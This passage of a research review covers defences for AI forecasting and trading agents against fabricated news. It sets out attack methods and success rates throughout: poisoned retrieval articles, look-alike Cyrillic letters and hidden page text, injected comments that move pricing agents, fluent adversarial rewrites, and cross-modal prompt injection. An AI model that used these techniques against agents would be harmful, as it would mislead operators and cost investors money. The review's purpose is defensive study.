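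Part of the necessary system exists. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of verified publishers that includes the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Agence France-Presse and the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle. These publishers hold certificates for signing their work under C2PA, an open standard for recording where media came from. The signed examples on IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* are videos and still images, but the standard also covers text. The software library *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements three methods for text, one of which stores the signed record in invisible characters. C2PA's guidance also lets publishers keep the record in a separate repository. An operator would have to check the signature before stripping invisible characters to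 remove hidden instructions.

With so few publishers on the list, a brokerage that accepted only signed articles would lose most of the news. It could still catch impostors by rejecting any article that is attributed to a publisher known to sign its text but has no valid signature.

Signatures also can't show that a story is true. According to IPTC's *Media Provenance*, the IPTC vouches only for the publisher's identity. The false report about a tariff pause that Reuters published in April 2025 would have carried a valid Reuters signature.

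A forecasting system has to check an article before making notes from it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about building rules. Its most effective defence excluded the text of any document not on a register, but the system had already extracted descriptions from the false documents while indexing them, and these still reached the model. The register also could not distinguish a false new document from a genuine new amendment. This problem would be worse for news, where almost every useful document is new.

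### Screening for machine-written text

Many attackers will use a language model to write their articles, so a defender can look for signs of machine writing. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which describes how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it) ]

If the model gave every token a probability of one third, the perplexity would be 3, the same as choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. Language models write by picking tokens they assign a high probability, so their text tends to have lower perplexity than text by people, who choose less predictable words.

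In Lu and Zhang's test, the false articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. With the threshold set to reject 5% of genuine articles, the filter removed every false one. It still removed 92% of false articles when a different model calculated the perplexity.

The filter gave little protection once the attacker changed one setting so that the writing model picked unlikely words more often. The median perplexity of the false articles rose to 5.8, and the filter caught only 31% of them. The articles that got through changed 67% of forecasts, compared with 75% without the filter. A stricter threshold would catch more false articles but would also reject more genuine news, because the perplexity ranges of the two now overlap.

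Some false articles pass without any such adjustment. Zhang and Stadie scored their false articles with a detector based on a related measure. Cohere's Command A wrote most of the stock articles, and 56% to 75% of those that Zhang and Stadie approved fell within the range of genuine news, depending on the period. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the prediction-market articles after reading genuine coverage of each topic, and 226 of 230 fell within the range. The detector used GPT-2, an old, small model, so a newer one might do better. The approved articles had also passed a simpler style check, which probably made them harder to detect.

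Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not reliably separate true news from false, because it would flag a true report that a journalist had drafted with a language model and pass a false one that a person had written unaided.

### Asking a model whether an article is genuine

A defender can instead ask a language model to judge what an article reports. In Zhang and Stadie's verification test, four models judged passages one at a time. Overall, they flagged 98% of the fabricated passages and 46% of the genuine ones, but the share of genuine passages flagged varied widely between models.

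| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |

None of the models could look anything up, and all the events happened after their training data ended. Their training data therefore couldn't help them tell a real takeover from an invented one, so they had to classify each report by how plausible it seemed. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every fabrication partly because it rejected reports so readily, including two-thirds of the genuine ones.

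*Passage filtering* uses the same question as a defence. The forecasting model first judges each of the five retrieved passages separately. The system deletes those the model considers fabricated, and the model forecasts from the rest. If none are left, which happened in 5% of cases, the model uses only the forecasting question.

With the false article among the five passages, filtering reduced the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, not far above the 17% that occurred by chance. On the ForecastBench questions, the rate fell from 67% to 17%. Without the filter, the attack lowered the forecasters' accuracy by about 25 percentage points on questions where the article was wrong, a loss that filtering reduced to nothing measurable.

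The filter removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles but also 34% of the genuine passages. A loss of this size was expected because the three models used as filters (all but Claude) had wrongly flagged an average of 38% in the verification test. When the researchers replaced the false article with a genuine new one, the filter deleted the new article 47% of the time. A brokerage would therefore lose nearly half of such articles, even though fresh news is the main reason for searching.

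The filter did not measurably reduce average accuracy on ordinary days, but it made the forecasts smaller. Only 37% of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on were still large enough, and in the same direction, with the filter on. An assistant using this filter would often have nothing to recommend, even when nobody was attacking it.

An attacker can also get past the filter by altering a real article. The researchers took 46 genuine articles and had a model change one fact in each to favour the attacker's side. The filter removed 35% of these, almost exactly the share of genuine passages it removes by mistake, so it effectively failed to detect the changes. The altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. That is less than half the effect of an invented article, because a single changed fact has to fit into a true story. The filter therefore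 makes the best available attack weaker, but it does not detect the attack that remains.

A filter that could search for other reports of the same event would have more evidence to use, but Zhang and Stadie did not test one.

### Keeping articles apart

A system can also let a false article through but limit its influence. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduced RobustRAG. This method splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A false passage can corrupt the answer from its own group but can't affect the answers from the other groups.

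Suppose the question is which mountain is highest, and nine genuine passages produce seven votes for Everest and two for K2. An attacker who adds one false passage can add only one vote for K2, so Everest still wins. In general, the result cannot change if the winner's lead is larger than the number of false passages, whatever they contain. On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct against any attacker limited to a small number of passages.

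Larger groups give each answer more evidence to draw on but leave fewer groups to outvote a corrupted one. Written answers are hard to count because the same vote can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest". Xiang and colleagues therefore count keywords or combine the model's probabilities for each next word. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) object in *ReliabilityRAG* that both methods lose information. Forecasts avoid the counting problem because they are already numbers, so a system can take their median.

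*Partitioned retrieval*, the version Zhang and Stadie tested, separates articles even earlier. It divides the whole news archive into eight parts, makes a forecast from each and reports the median, which is the average of the fourth and fifth forecasts in order of size.

Suppose the eight forecasts for Pellow Foods' share price are, in percent,

0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6

The median is (0.8 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.9. An attacker who wants a fall gets false articles into three parts and turns those forecasts into −10. The worst case is that they replace the three highest:

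−10, −10, −10, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0

The median falls to (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3, still within the range of the genuine forecasts. Three corrupted forecasts cannot push it outside that range, however extreme, because the fourth and fifth values always lie between the lowest and highest genuine ones. If the attacker corrupts a fourth forecast, the median becomes (−10 + 0.2) / 2 = −4.9.

But staying within the range does not guarantee the same decision. Suppose the genuine forecasts lie on both sides of zero:

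−0.9, −0.6, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7

The median forecast is −0.2, a small fall. If one false article changes the −0.9 forecast to +5, the fourth and fifth values become −0.1 and 0.2, and the median becomes +0.05, a small rise. For a predicted rise to withstand three corrupted forecasts, the average of the two lowest forecasts must be above zero. Many short-term share forecasts are too close to zero to meet that condition.

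In Zhang and Stadie's main test, the reversal rate was 82% when all eight forecasts used the false article and 14% when partitioning confined it to one. This comparison overstates the benefit of partitioning, since an ordinary system seldom finds the article in all eight searches. When the systems searched for themselves, partitioning reduced the reversal rate only from 20% to 15% on one set of questions. An identical system without partitioning has a reversal rate of about 9% by chance.

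When four articles presented the same event in different ways, 38% of opposing forecasts reversed with partitioning and 33% without it. The difference is within the range of chance, so the defence had stopped helping. The articles were in different parts of the archive, and the share of forecasts that drew on at least one of them rose from 14% to 36%.

A single article reached 14% of forecasts. If it had stayed in one part, it could have reached at most one in eight, or 12.5%, so it may have spread further than intended. The system probably cut articles into passages before dividing them into parts, which put passages from the same article in different parts. Keeping whole articles together would prevent this. Keeping each publisher's articles together would go further, but Zhang and Stadie did not test that.

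Partitioning cannot distinguish a false exclusive from a true one. If only one newspaper reports that Pellow's factory has burned down, only one forecast in eight will reflect the fire. The defence reduced the response to genuine new articles by about a third. It also changed 21% of decisions on days without an attack, compared with 9% from rerunning the undefended system.

An operator who cannot divide an archive can still separate the articles after the search. Lu and Zhang made one forecast from each article the search returned and another with no article, then took the median. This improved their forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because their small models tend to raise their probabilities when they read several articles together. With one false article, 18% of forecasts changed sides, compared with 56% without the defence. With five false articles, 52% did, because most of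 the roughly seven forecasts then came from false articles and so determined the median.

More elaborate ways of combining answers have similar limits. Shen and colleagues get an answer from each document and keep the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another, preferring those that rank higher in the search. Their proof assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are false. The method also relies on a second model to detect contradictions, which is a problem in forecasting because genuine news about a company often supports opposite predictions. *PRA-RAG* (2026) compares many small combinations of passages and looks for the region where more than half of them lie close together. This works only if most combinations contain no false passages. If a system takes ten passages two at a time and three are false, 24 of the 45 pairs contain at least one false passage.

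### Combining the filter with the partitions

Partitioning fails when there are several invented articles, but the filter nearly always catches these. The filter misses a genuine article that has been altered, but partitioning can keep that article from reaching most of the forecasts. Zhang and Stadie therefore ran the filter inside each of the eight parts. The table shows the share of opposing forecasts that reversed when the systems did their own searches.

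| False articles in the archive | Partitioning only | Partitioning and filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented, told in different ways | 38% | 11% |
| 1 altered genuine article | 12% | 6% |
| 4 copies of an altered article | 17% | 7% |
| 8 copies of an altered article | 19% | 14% |
| 16 copies of an altered article | 26% | 18% |

With up to four articles, the combination kept reversals near the 9% that occur by chance. An invented article got past the filter in less than 1% of individual forecasts, but an altered article got past it in about half of the forecasts whose search had found one. With 16 copies, an altered article got past the filter in 38% of individual forecasts, enough to move many of the medians.

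Zhang and Stadie count the combination as beaten at 16 copies because reversals had risen by at least ten percentage points since four copies, a threshold they set beforehand. The result comes from only 42 questions, and the 18% reversal rate is still far below the rates for undefended systems that have read an invented article. The difference from chance reversals is uncertain, although the share of decisions that changed (17%, compared with 9% by chance) suggests a real effect. Zhang and Stadie did not test more than 16 copies or articles designed to get past the filter, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

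On days without an attack, the combination discarded 39% of the genuine passages and changed 29% of decisions, including those that would have changed by chance. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Each forecast required eight searches and 48 model calls, 40 to judge the passages and eight to make the forecasts. Delay and lost news are likely to matter more than the money. A single-search forecast cost about $0.003 in these tests, so 48 calls at that price would cost about 14 cents, less than the 26 cents the researchers paid for each AIA forecast.

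The combination also requires control of the search index. A brokerage can divide its own archive of licensed news into eight parts, but it can't do this with the index of a commercial web search. The systems that search the open web also found the false article most often. They can still filter the articles or, as Lu and Zhang did, separate them after the search, but nobody has tested the two together.

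### Counting independent sources

Both teams of researchers suggest requiring confirmation from independent sources. Someone faking the Pellow order would then need several believable reports that appeared to come from different places. It is hard to tell which reports are independent, however. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) defines a source's evidence root as the place its support for a claim ultimately comes from, and requires at least two different roots for each claim. The Reuters and CNBC reports of the tariff pause would count as one root, because Reuters was citing CNBC.

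Ordinary news contains a lot of copying. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or licensed content. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles.

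Language models often mistake these copies for confirmation. The test claims were about invented people, so the models had only the reports to judge by. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of false claims after seeing one report and 90% after seeing three identical reports from different outlets. Telling phi4 that all three came from one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected when given the same note, rejecting every claim, true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of false claims after seeing just one report, so removing copies could do little to reduce its errors.

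Metales and colleagues therefore grouped the copies into chains and showed the judging model only one report from each chain. They recognised close copies by their shared runs of five words, but this test missed every article that a language model had reworded. For those, they compared the names, dates, figures and quotations in the two articles:

novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later report

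A rewrite usually repeats the original's facts, while an independent reporter tends to find another witness or figure. The system treated a later report as a copy if its novelty was below 0.4. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, and 74% when phi4 had added invented details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.

The researchers then inserted true and false claims into real news articles. The table shows the share of false claims that phi4 accepted.

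| How the false claim spread | All reports shown | One report per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Rewrites | 67% | 14% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two sources working together | 62% | 61% |

The figure for reprints is too favourable because the researchers had used the same test for shared words to find those chains. The share of true claims accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points for phi4, but by 10 points for the smaller Llama 3.2.

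The method fails when two sources agree on a lie and write their stories separately, since neither is a copy. It also detected only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, such as a press release, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own.

A fixed rule that accepts any claim with two separate chains performed badly. It accepted 99% of the false claims from sources working together, but only half of the true ones, because the other half had a single source. Missed copies can also defeat such a rule. If a detector recognises each of ten copies with a probability of 92%, the chance that it misses at least one is

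1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

The missed copy then counts as a second source. In practice, the misses were concentrated in a few groups of rewrites, so fewer false claims got through than calculated.

Deleting whole groups of similar articles is riskier than reducing each group to one report. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a case in which five false passages formed a separate group and the system removed them. In another case, five false passages and four correct ones were similar enough to be grouped together, and the system discarded too much. A true story that many outlets cover will also produce similar articles, so an operator should keep at least one of them.

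Coordinated articles are easier to spot during a search than when they enter the archive. In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), the best check on entry caught 4.2% of coordinated attacks, while a check during the search caught all of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. The search check flagged any tight group of recent documents that appeared in the results for only one question, because documents on a genuine new topic appear in the results for many different questions. Real news about a little-known company like Pellow may interest so few people that it would look much like a coordinated attack.

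Nobody has measured how much genuine news a forecaster would lose by requiring independent sources. Zhang and Stadie suggest starting with the AIA Forecaster's supervisor, which already flags events mentioned in only one report. A rule could reduce the weight of such events without extra model calls, though it would also reduce the weight of true exclusives. Metales and colleagues found that a model's answers change when it is allowed to answer "unsure". Given that option, phi4 chose it for 68% of the false claims with one report, but for only 4% of those with three copies of a report. A forecaster that first removes the copies could use the same option to wait for a second source.

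## Protecting agents that trade on news

A trading agent that waits for a second source may miss a good price, whereas a forecaster that can answer "unsure" loses little by waiting. But if the agent trades on a false story, its money is already in the market when the denial arrives. An operator can clean the text before the agent reads it, check the text's claims, or use several agents so that one deceived agent does not decide the trade alone.

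### From a headline to an order

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a trading system whose steps are easy to follow. A neural network reads the last 50 days of prices and trading volumes and forecasts the next day's price change. A language model matches each headline to a company and scores its tone from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), and the system averages the scores over a week. It then combines the two signals, using fixed weights w₁ and w₂:

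score = w₁ × forecast change + w₂ × average tone

If the score is above a threshold, the system buys the share. If the score is equally far below zero, the system bets that the price will fall. Otherwise it holds cash. The order goes through the next morning.

Suppose the forecast for Pellow Foods is a 1% rise, the weekly average tone of its headlines is 0.2, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.02. The score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029, so the system buys. If someone alters one day's headlines so that their tone falls from 0.6 to −0.8, the weekly average falls by 1.4 / 7 = 0.2, to zero. The score is then 0.009, so the system does not buy.

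The agent that Wang and Saxena tested has no such formula. A single call to a language model turns the prices, news and current position into an order. The weight of the news is set inside the model, where the operator cannot look it up or cap it.

During the Associated Press hoax of April 2013, a supervised trading desk had about three minutes to notice something was wrong. An agent with no supervisor may have finished trading by then. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, an agent with $20,000 to spend bought about $16,000 of shares after each false news item that favoured buying.

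Requiring a person to approve each order is only a partial remedy, because an agent with a memory can act on a false story days later. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an invented case in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, in which an altered headline about an analyst's upgrade enters an agent's memory on day 1. The agent buys on day 3 and again, with approval, on day 5. Nobody investigates until a loss on day 9.

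### Look-alike letters and hidden text

Some alterations are invisible to people but change what software reads. A computer stores each letter as a number, and the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different numbers although they look the same. A headline about Alphabet that contains a few Cyrillic letters looks normal, but a model may no longer recognise the company. A web page can also contain text hidden by its formatting, and a program that collects the page's text may pass this hidden text to the model.

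Rizvani and colleagues tested both tricks with an attacker who could alter the headlines about one company on one day. They ran about 8,000 simulations, covering ten large US companies on each day of a 14-month period. The language model was FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text. It failed to match 99% of the headlines altered with look-alike letters to the right company. Hidden bad news reversed the tone of 66% of the headlines it was added to.

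Without an attack, the system earned 19.2% over the 14 months. Look-alike letters reduced this by an average of 3.67 percentage points and hidden text by 3.18. The largest reduction was 17.7 points, which is described in the paper as a fall in annual returns but covers the full 14 months. At the other extreme, an attack raised the return by 4.58 points.

One day can matter this much because a missed trade changes how much money is available for later ones. Both tricks caused their largest loss on the same day, on trades in Tesla, and by the same amount, so the loss probably depended more on which trade went wrong than on how the attacker altered the headline. An attacker could not have known in advance which day to choose, so the average is a better guide to the risk than the maximum.

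*Unicode normalisation*, which is available in most programming languages, replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones. It does not change Cyrillic letters into Latin ones, because they are different letters in Unicode. An operator also needs a table that maps look-alikes to Latin letters. Rizvani and colleagues wrote one for Cyrillic that undid every replacement in their tests and took less than a tenth of a second per headline.

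Such a table cannot safely replace every lookalike character. A vertical bar can pass for a lowercase "l", but genuine headlines use bars as separators, so replacing every bar would damage real news. In an English-language feed, flagging any word that mixes two alphabets would catch many other cases without changing the text.

Hidden text needs a different check. Of four popular programs for collecting web text, only newspaper3k removed it, while Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept it. Deleting text that the page marks as hidden misses text that is invisibly small or almost the same colour as the background. A more thorough check displays the page as a browser would, reads the text from the image with character recognition, and compares it with the collected text. Any collected phrase missing from the image is suspect. Character recognition can also turn look-alike letters back into ordinary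 ones, because it works only from their shape. But Rizvani and colleagues warn that earlier research found it unreliable as a defence.

Many firms never see the original web page of a news story. In a survey of 27 finance practitioners, 16 said that data suppliers prepare the news for their models. These firms should ask their suppliers whether and how they clean it, and whether they keep both the page's original code and a picture of the page.

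A different model can also help. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched 88% of headlines correctly when they contained look-alike letters, compared with 50% for GPT-5 and 1% for FinBERT. But when there was no attack, the system earned 16.8% with o3 and 19.2% with FinBERT. This difference in earnings comes from one simulated period and may not recur, but cleaning the text takes so little computation that an operator need not choose a model for its resistance to look-alike letters.

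### When only the presentation changes

An attacker can also influence an agent without hiding anything or changing any prices. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, studied agents that set the prices of competing products in a simulated market. An attacking competitor could change how market data appeared to one agent by writing a price of $1.47 as "147 cents", listing the firms in a different order, or adding a general comment about the market.

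Lee and Park measured the effect on the firms' average profit:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means the firms earn what they would under normal competition, 1 means they earn as much as a monopoly, and a negative index means they earn less than under competition. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it moved the index by more than 0.5 in either direction.

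The comments had the largest effect. The table shows how three commercial models responded when the attacker added one sentence saying that demand was weak. It also shows two defences, one that deleted the comment and one that told the agent to keep its price within set limits and corrected any price outside them.

| Model | No attack | Comment added | Comment deleted | Price limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
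| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | 0.61 | −1.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 0.08 | −1.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 0.59 | −1.09 |

Deleting the comment worked well. GPT-4o's index stayed below its original level, but each figure averages only five runs, which varied widely, so this may be due to chance. The price limits helped little, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 the result was worse than with no defence. The limits applied to only one firm, while the index depends on all of them. In markets with two firms, the other firm's price moved 83% to 99% as much as the target's, so a company can lose money because someone deceived its competitor's agent.

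Neutral sentences in the same place had much less effect, which suggests that the models responded to the comment's content. Larger models were not consistently safer. Among four sizes of Qwen, the second smallest was the most affected.

Deleting comments did no harm in this simulation because demand never changed and the agents already had all the information they needed. Outside the simulation, a comment about weak demand for biscuits might be true, and a trading agent that never read comments would miss it. Putting every figure in the same format and order loses no information, so a brokerage can do that whether or not it deletes comments. Lee and Park's cleaning program did this only for some formats, with mixed results.

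### Fluent text that cleaning leaves in place

Cleaning the text also fails when every character is ordinary and visible. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, took real tweets about companies, replaced one word with a near-synonym and added the result to the input as a quoted tweet. In one example, replacing "filled" with "exercised" changed a model's prediction from a rise to a fall. The most effective choice of word changed 16.4% to 19.7% of correct predictions in three older models, compared with 4.5% to 11.9% for a random choice. In simulated trading over about two years, the attack cost an investor who started with $10,000 an extra $3,200.

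*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents ChameleonAttack, a more recent attack that succeeds much more often. The attack uses the target model's parameters to find a string of words that changes the model's answer. A second language model turns the string into fluent text, which the attacker adds to the original passage.

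| Defence of FinBERT | ChameleonAttack | An earlier attack that adds garbled text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 75.4% |
| Filter for unpredictable text | 88.0% | 60.5% |
| Detector trained on attacks | 85.0% | 55.0% |
| Model trained on attacks | 75.0% | 40.0% |

All three defences worked better against garbled text. ChameleonAttack reduced the accuracy of FinRobot, a financial agent, from 89% to 36% when the agent ran on the small model Qwen3-8B.

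The attack adds passages to the text, which can change its meaning, although the paper describes the attack as preserving it. The evidence for that description is an automatic similarity score, which averaged 0.85 out of 1, and a language model judged whether the text sounded natural. Some of the added text may therefore have given readers a real reason to change their minds.

The attack depends on access to the model's parameters. When the researchers chose the words at random instead, success fell to 12.3%. Anyone can download FinBERT, so a firm that uses it is more exposed than one with a private model. However, an attack built on a similar public model might also work on the private one.

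### Checking what the news claims

An attacker can manipulate a trading agent by inventing an event, without using hidden characters or having access to the model's parameters. Wang and Saxena tested this on 15 US stocks in about 10,000 decisions. False information changed the agent's decision in 61.7% of trials, and injected instructions did so in 13.8%. A quarter of the injected instructions were attempts to misuse tools the agent did not have, and excluding them raises the 13.8% to 16.2%.

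Specific invented events worked best, at 79%, and vague claims about market mood worked worst, at 51%. The rate also varied from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. The study has no control that replaces the false item with a harmless one, so some of the effect may come from adding any text.

When the researchers removed either the named source or the urgent wording from one false report that had always succeeded, it failed every time. Adding a phrase such as "unconfirmed reports" to false items reduced their success by 60% to 80%. The evidence is thin, since each report was tested on a single stock with five runs per version, but it suggests that the agent judges a claim by how it sounds. Deleting named sources and urgent wording from all incoming news would protect the agent but would also stop it from acting on genuine reports.

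When a news item names a source, the operator can check the claim against that source. If an item says that a regulator has acted, for example, software can look for the regulator's own announcement. False reports about regulation succeeded most often, at 67%, so it would make sense to check these first. Wang and Saxena suggest acting only on claims that the company or authority has itself published, for instance in an official filing. The agent would then miss true stories first reported elsewhere, and it would still accept a fraudulent filing like the one about Avon in 2015.

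The agent's current plan also affects what can deceive it. A panel of false technical indicators succeeded 91% of the time when the agent had planned to do nothing, but only 12% when it had planned to buy. In the second case, the real indicators already supported buying. Invented events worked in both cases, and they contradicted nothing the agent could see.

Setting the agent to trade cautiously reduced the attacks' average success rate from 70% to 28%. All of the remaining successes were on the two stocks it had planned to buy, where caution gave no protection. A tester should therefore try each attack from several starting positions. In the study, no attack succeeded when the agent already owned the share, but this is weak evidence of resistance because the agent was going to sell anyway, so a false story that made it sell did not count as a change.

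In Wang and Saxena's tests, surrounding a false item with up to 240 other headlines did not protect the agent, and the attack succeeded every time. Zhang and Stadie had found that competing coverage can protect a forecaster, but in their study it did so by keeping the false article out of the search results. Wang and Saxena's agent always received the false item, and the other headlines were about the economy in general. Including a genuine report that denied the story would better test whether more news helps.

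The agent already checks on its own whether a news item names the right company. False items that named a different company succeeded only 7% of the time. An operator who retrains or replaces the model should test that the agent still makes this check.

An agent can also check news against past prices. In their AutoRedTrader study of an agent trading Bitcoin, Liu and colleagues gave the agent a short summary of the last 30 days of trading and of what had followed similar periods in the past. The share of decisions changed by false news fell from 26.67% to 18.33%. The test covered 60 trading days, so the number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11, which could be chance. The check is also weak when genuine news contradicts the recent trend, as important news often does.

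### Larger and reasoning models

Wang and Saxena repeated five of their most successful attacks on two more capable models. The table shows how often each type of false item changed the decision, across five stocks with three runs each. Two of the five attacks used invented events, so that type counts twice in the average.

| Model | Invented event | Market mood | False indicators | Several apparent sources | Average |
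|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o and the reasoning model GPT-5 have almost the same average but different weaknesses. GPT-4o resisted false indicators, probably because it detected that they contradicted the real ones, but it had nothing to compare invented events with. GPT-5 ignored invented events about the two stocks it did not hold, but those about the three it did hold succeeded between 33% and 100% of the time. False indicators misled GPT-5 more often than they misled either of the other models.

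These items were labeled as adversarial, which can make a model look safer than it is. The sample is also small, and the attacks were chosen because they worked on GPT-4o-mini, so they may not be the best ones against GPT-5.

None of these trading studies tested the flagship models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and Stadie's forecasting tests, in which newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 also followed false articles. Better reasoning helps a model notice contradictions in what it has read, but the model cannot determine by reasoning alone whether an event took place.

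### Coordinators, chains and debates

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena compared three arrangements, all ending with the same trader:

- With a coordinator, three analysts separately study the company, the price indicators and the market's mood. The coordinator weighs their reports and advises the trader.
- In a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader.
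- In a debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.

The table shows how often false information changed the trade. The last column compares each arrangement's decisions under attack with its own decisions without one, which is the fairer test.

| Arrangement | Invented event | Selected evidence | All five types | Against its own clean decisions |
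|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 100% | 62% | 75% | 75% |
| Debate | 100% | 88% | 74.5% | 83.5% |
| Chain | 12% | 47% | 28.5% | 31.0% |
| Coordinator | 12% | 20% | 9.0% | 9.5% |

The false story appeared in at least one analyst's report in every run, whatever the arrangement. The coordinator and the chain passed on a cautious summary, and the trader usually decided not to act. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until all three appeared to agree on it. This resembles the mistake of counting copied news reports as confirmation, and it means that adding more agents does not always make a system safer.

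The results come from eight stocks and only one false item of each type. The researchers did not test whether the coordinator would act on a true report of a sudden event. A system that ignores a false report of an arrest might also ignore a true one, and the cautious summaries that protected the trader would then cost it money. A brokerage could test this by replaying real announcements that moved prices and counting how many the system acts on.

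Two other studies support the idea that how agents are organized matters but does not guarantee safety. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) fed teams of trading agents systematically negative social media posts, which changed the views of analysts and coordinators and worsened returns, though some arrangements reduced the effect. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) tested four arrangements against attackers who plant material on the web and an attacker who has altered the instructions of an agent inside the system. According to Wang and Saxena, it concluded that no arrangement is inherently robust. A coordinator is well placed to stop false news, which would also make it a valuable target for an attacker inside the system.

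Nobody has yet tested a coordinator against false items written specifically to persuade it. Wang and Saxena tested such items only against the debate, which ordinary false items already misled so easily that tailoring them made little difference.

### Why the success rates differ

These studies report very different numbers, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | System | What the attacker changes | Measure | Result |
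|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Agent trading 15 stocks | Adds one false item | Decisions changed | 61.7% |
| Liu and colleagues (AutoRedTrader) | Agent trading Bitcoin | Edits genuine news and the agent's instructions | Decisions changed | 26.7% |
| Rizvani and colleagues | System trading ten stocks | Alters one day's headlines about one company | Average change in 14-month return | −3.67 and −3.18 points |
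| Lee and Park | Agents setting product prices | Changes how market data appear | Change in a profit index | About 1.1 to 2.5 for three commercial models |

Only the first two results are directly comparable. Wang and Saxena put a striking invented event in front of the agent every time. AutoRedTrader's small edits had to get past a detector, and the agent then had to find the altered articles among genuine ones. Some of AutoRedTrader's success also depended on access that an outsider would not have. The rate was 23.3% without the changes to the agent's instructions and 21.7% without feedback about which earlier attacks had worked. Both figures are for an attacker who is always active, so they don't show what share of its trades a real agent would make on false news.

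The studies all used simulations, and none documents such an attack on a language-model agent trading real money. That is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because an attacked agent can still make money and the victim might not notice. Rizvani's system remained profitable even after the most damaging attack. In the AutoRedTrader study, the agent earned 23.5% without false news and 22.3% with it, while three cruder attacks raised its return to between 40% and 53%. When Wang and Saxena fed their agent false good news every day for two months, it ended an average of $1,309 better off on $10,000, mostly because one of the six stocks rose sharply.

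An operator who watches only the account balance could therefore mistake an attack for good trading. Rerunning a decision without a suspicious headline would show whether the headline caused the trade. Ren and colleagues looked for ten kinds of evidence in studies of trading agents and found reruns on identical inputs least often.

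## Protecting models that combine text, images and charts

An operator can test whether a suspicious headline caused a trade by rerunning the trading assistant without it. A chart's effect is harder to isolate, because the model reads the chart together with the words around it. Suppose an investor gives the assistant a page from Pellow Foods' half-year report and asks how fast biscuit sales are growing. The page contains a bar chart of those sales with the caption "Sales surge". The answer depends on the chart, the caption and the question, and changing one can alter how the model reads the others.

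### How a picture becomes part of the prompt

A language model cannot process a picture directly. A second neural network, the vision encoder, turns the picture into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe its contents. Another component converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, write the result as a single sequence:

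input = [v₁, v₂, …, vₖ, t₁, t₂, …, tₙ]

For the Pellow page, the v vectors come from the chart, and the t vectors come from the caption and the question. Each layer of the model recalculates the vectors using others in the sequence, so the question's vectors soon also contain information about the bars in the chart.

Yang and colleagues located the layers in one small model where the question changes how the model represents a picture. They showed the model pictures of animals and trained a simple classifier for each layer to name the animal from the model's internal state. Rewording the question had little effect on the classifiers' accuracy, but asking about a plant instead of an animal reduced it by about 25% in layers 13 to 15.

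A flaw in the image encoder can affect the whole answer. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) explain that encoders inherit the weaknesses of the image models they come from, and that a misread image then distorts the combined representation. Three problems can arise, and each needs its own defence.

| Problem | In the Pellow report | Main defence |
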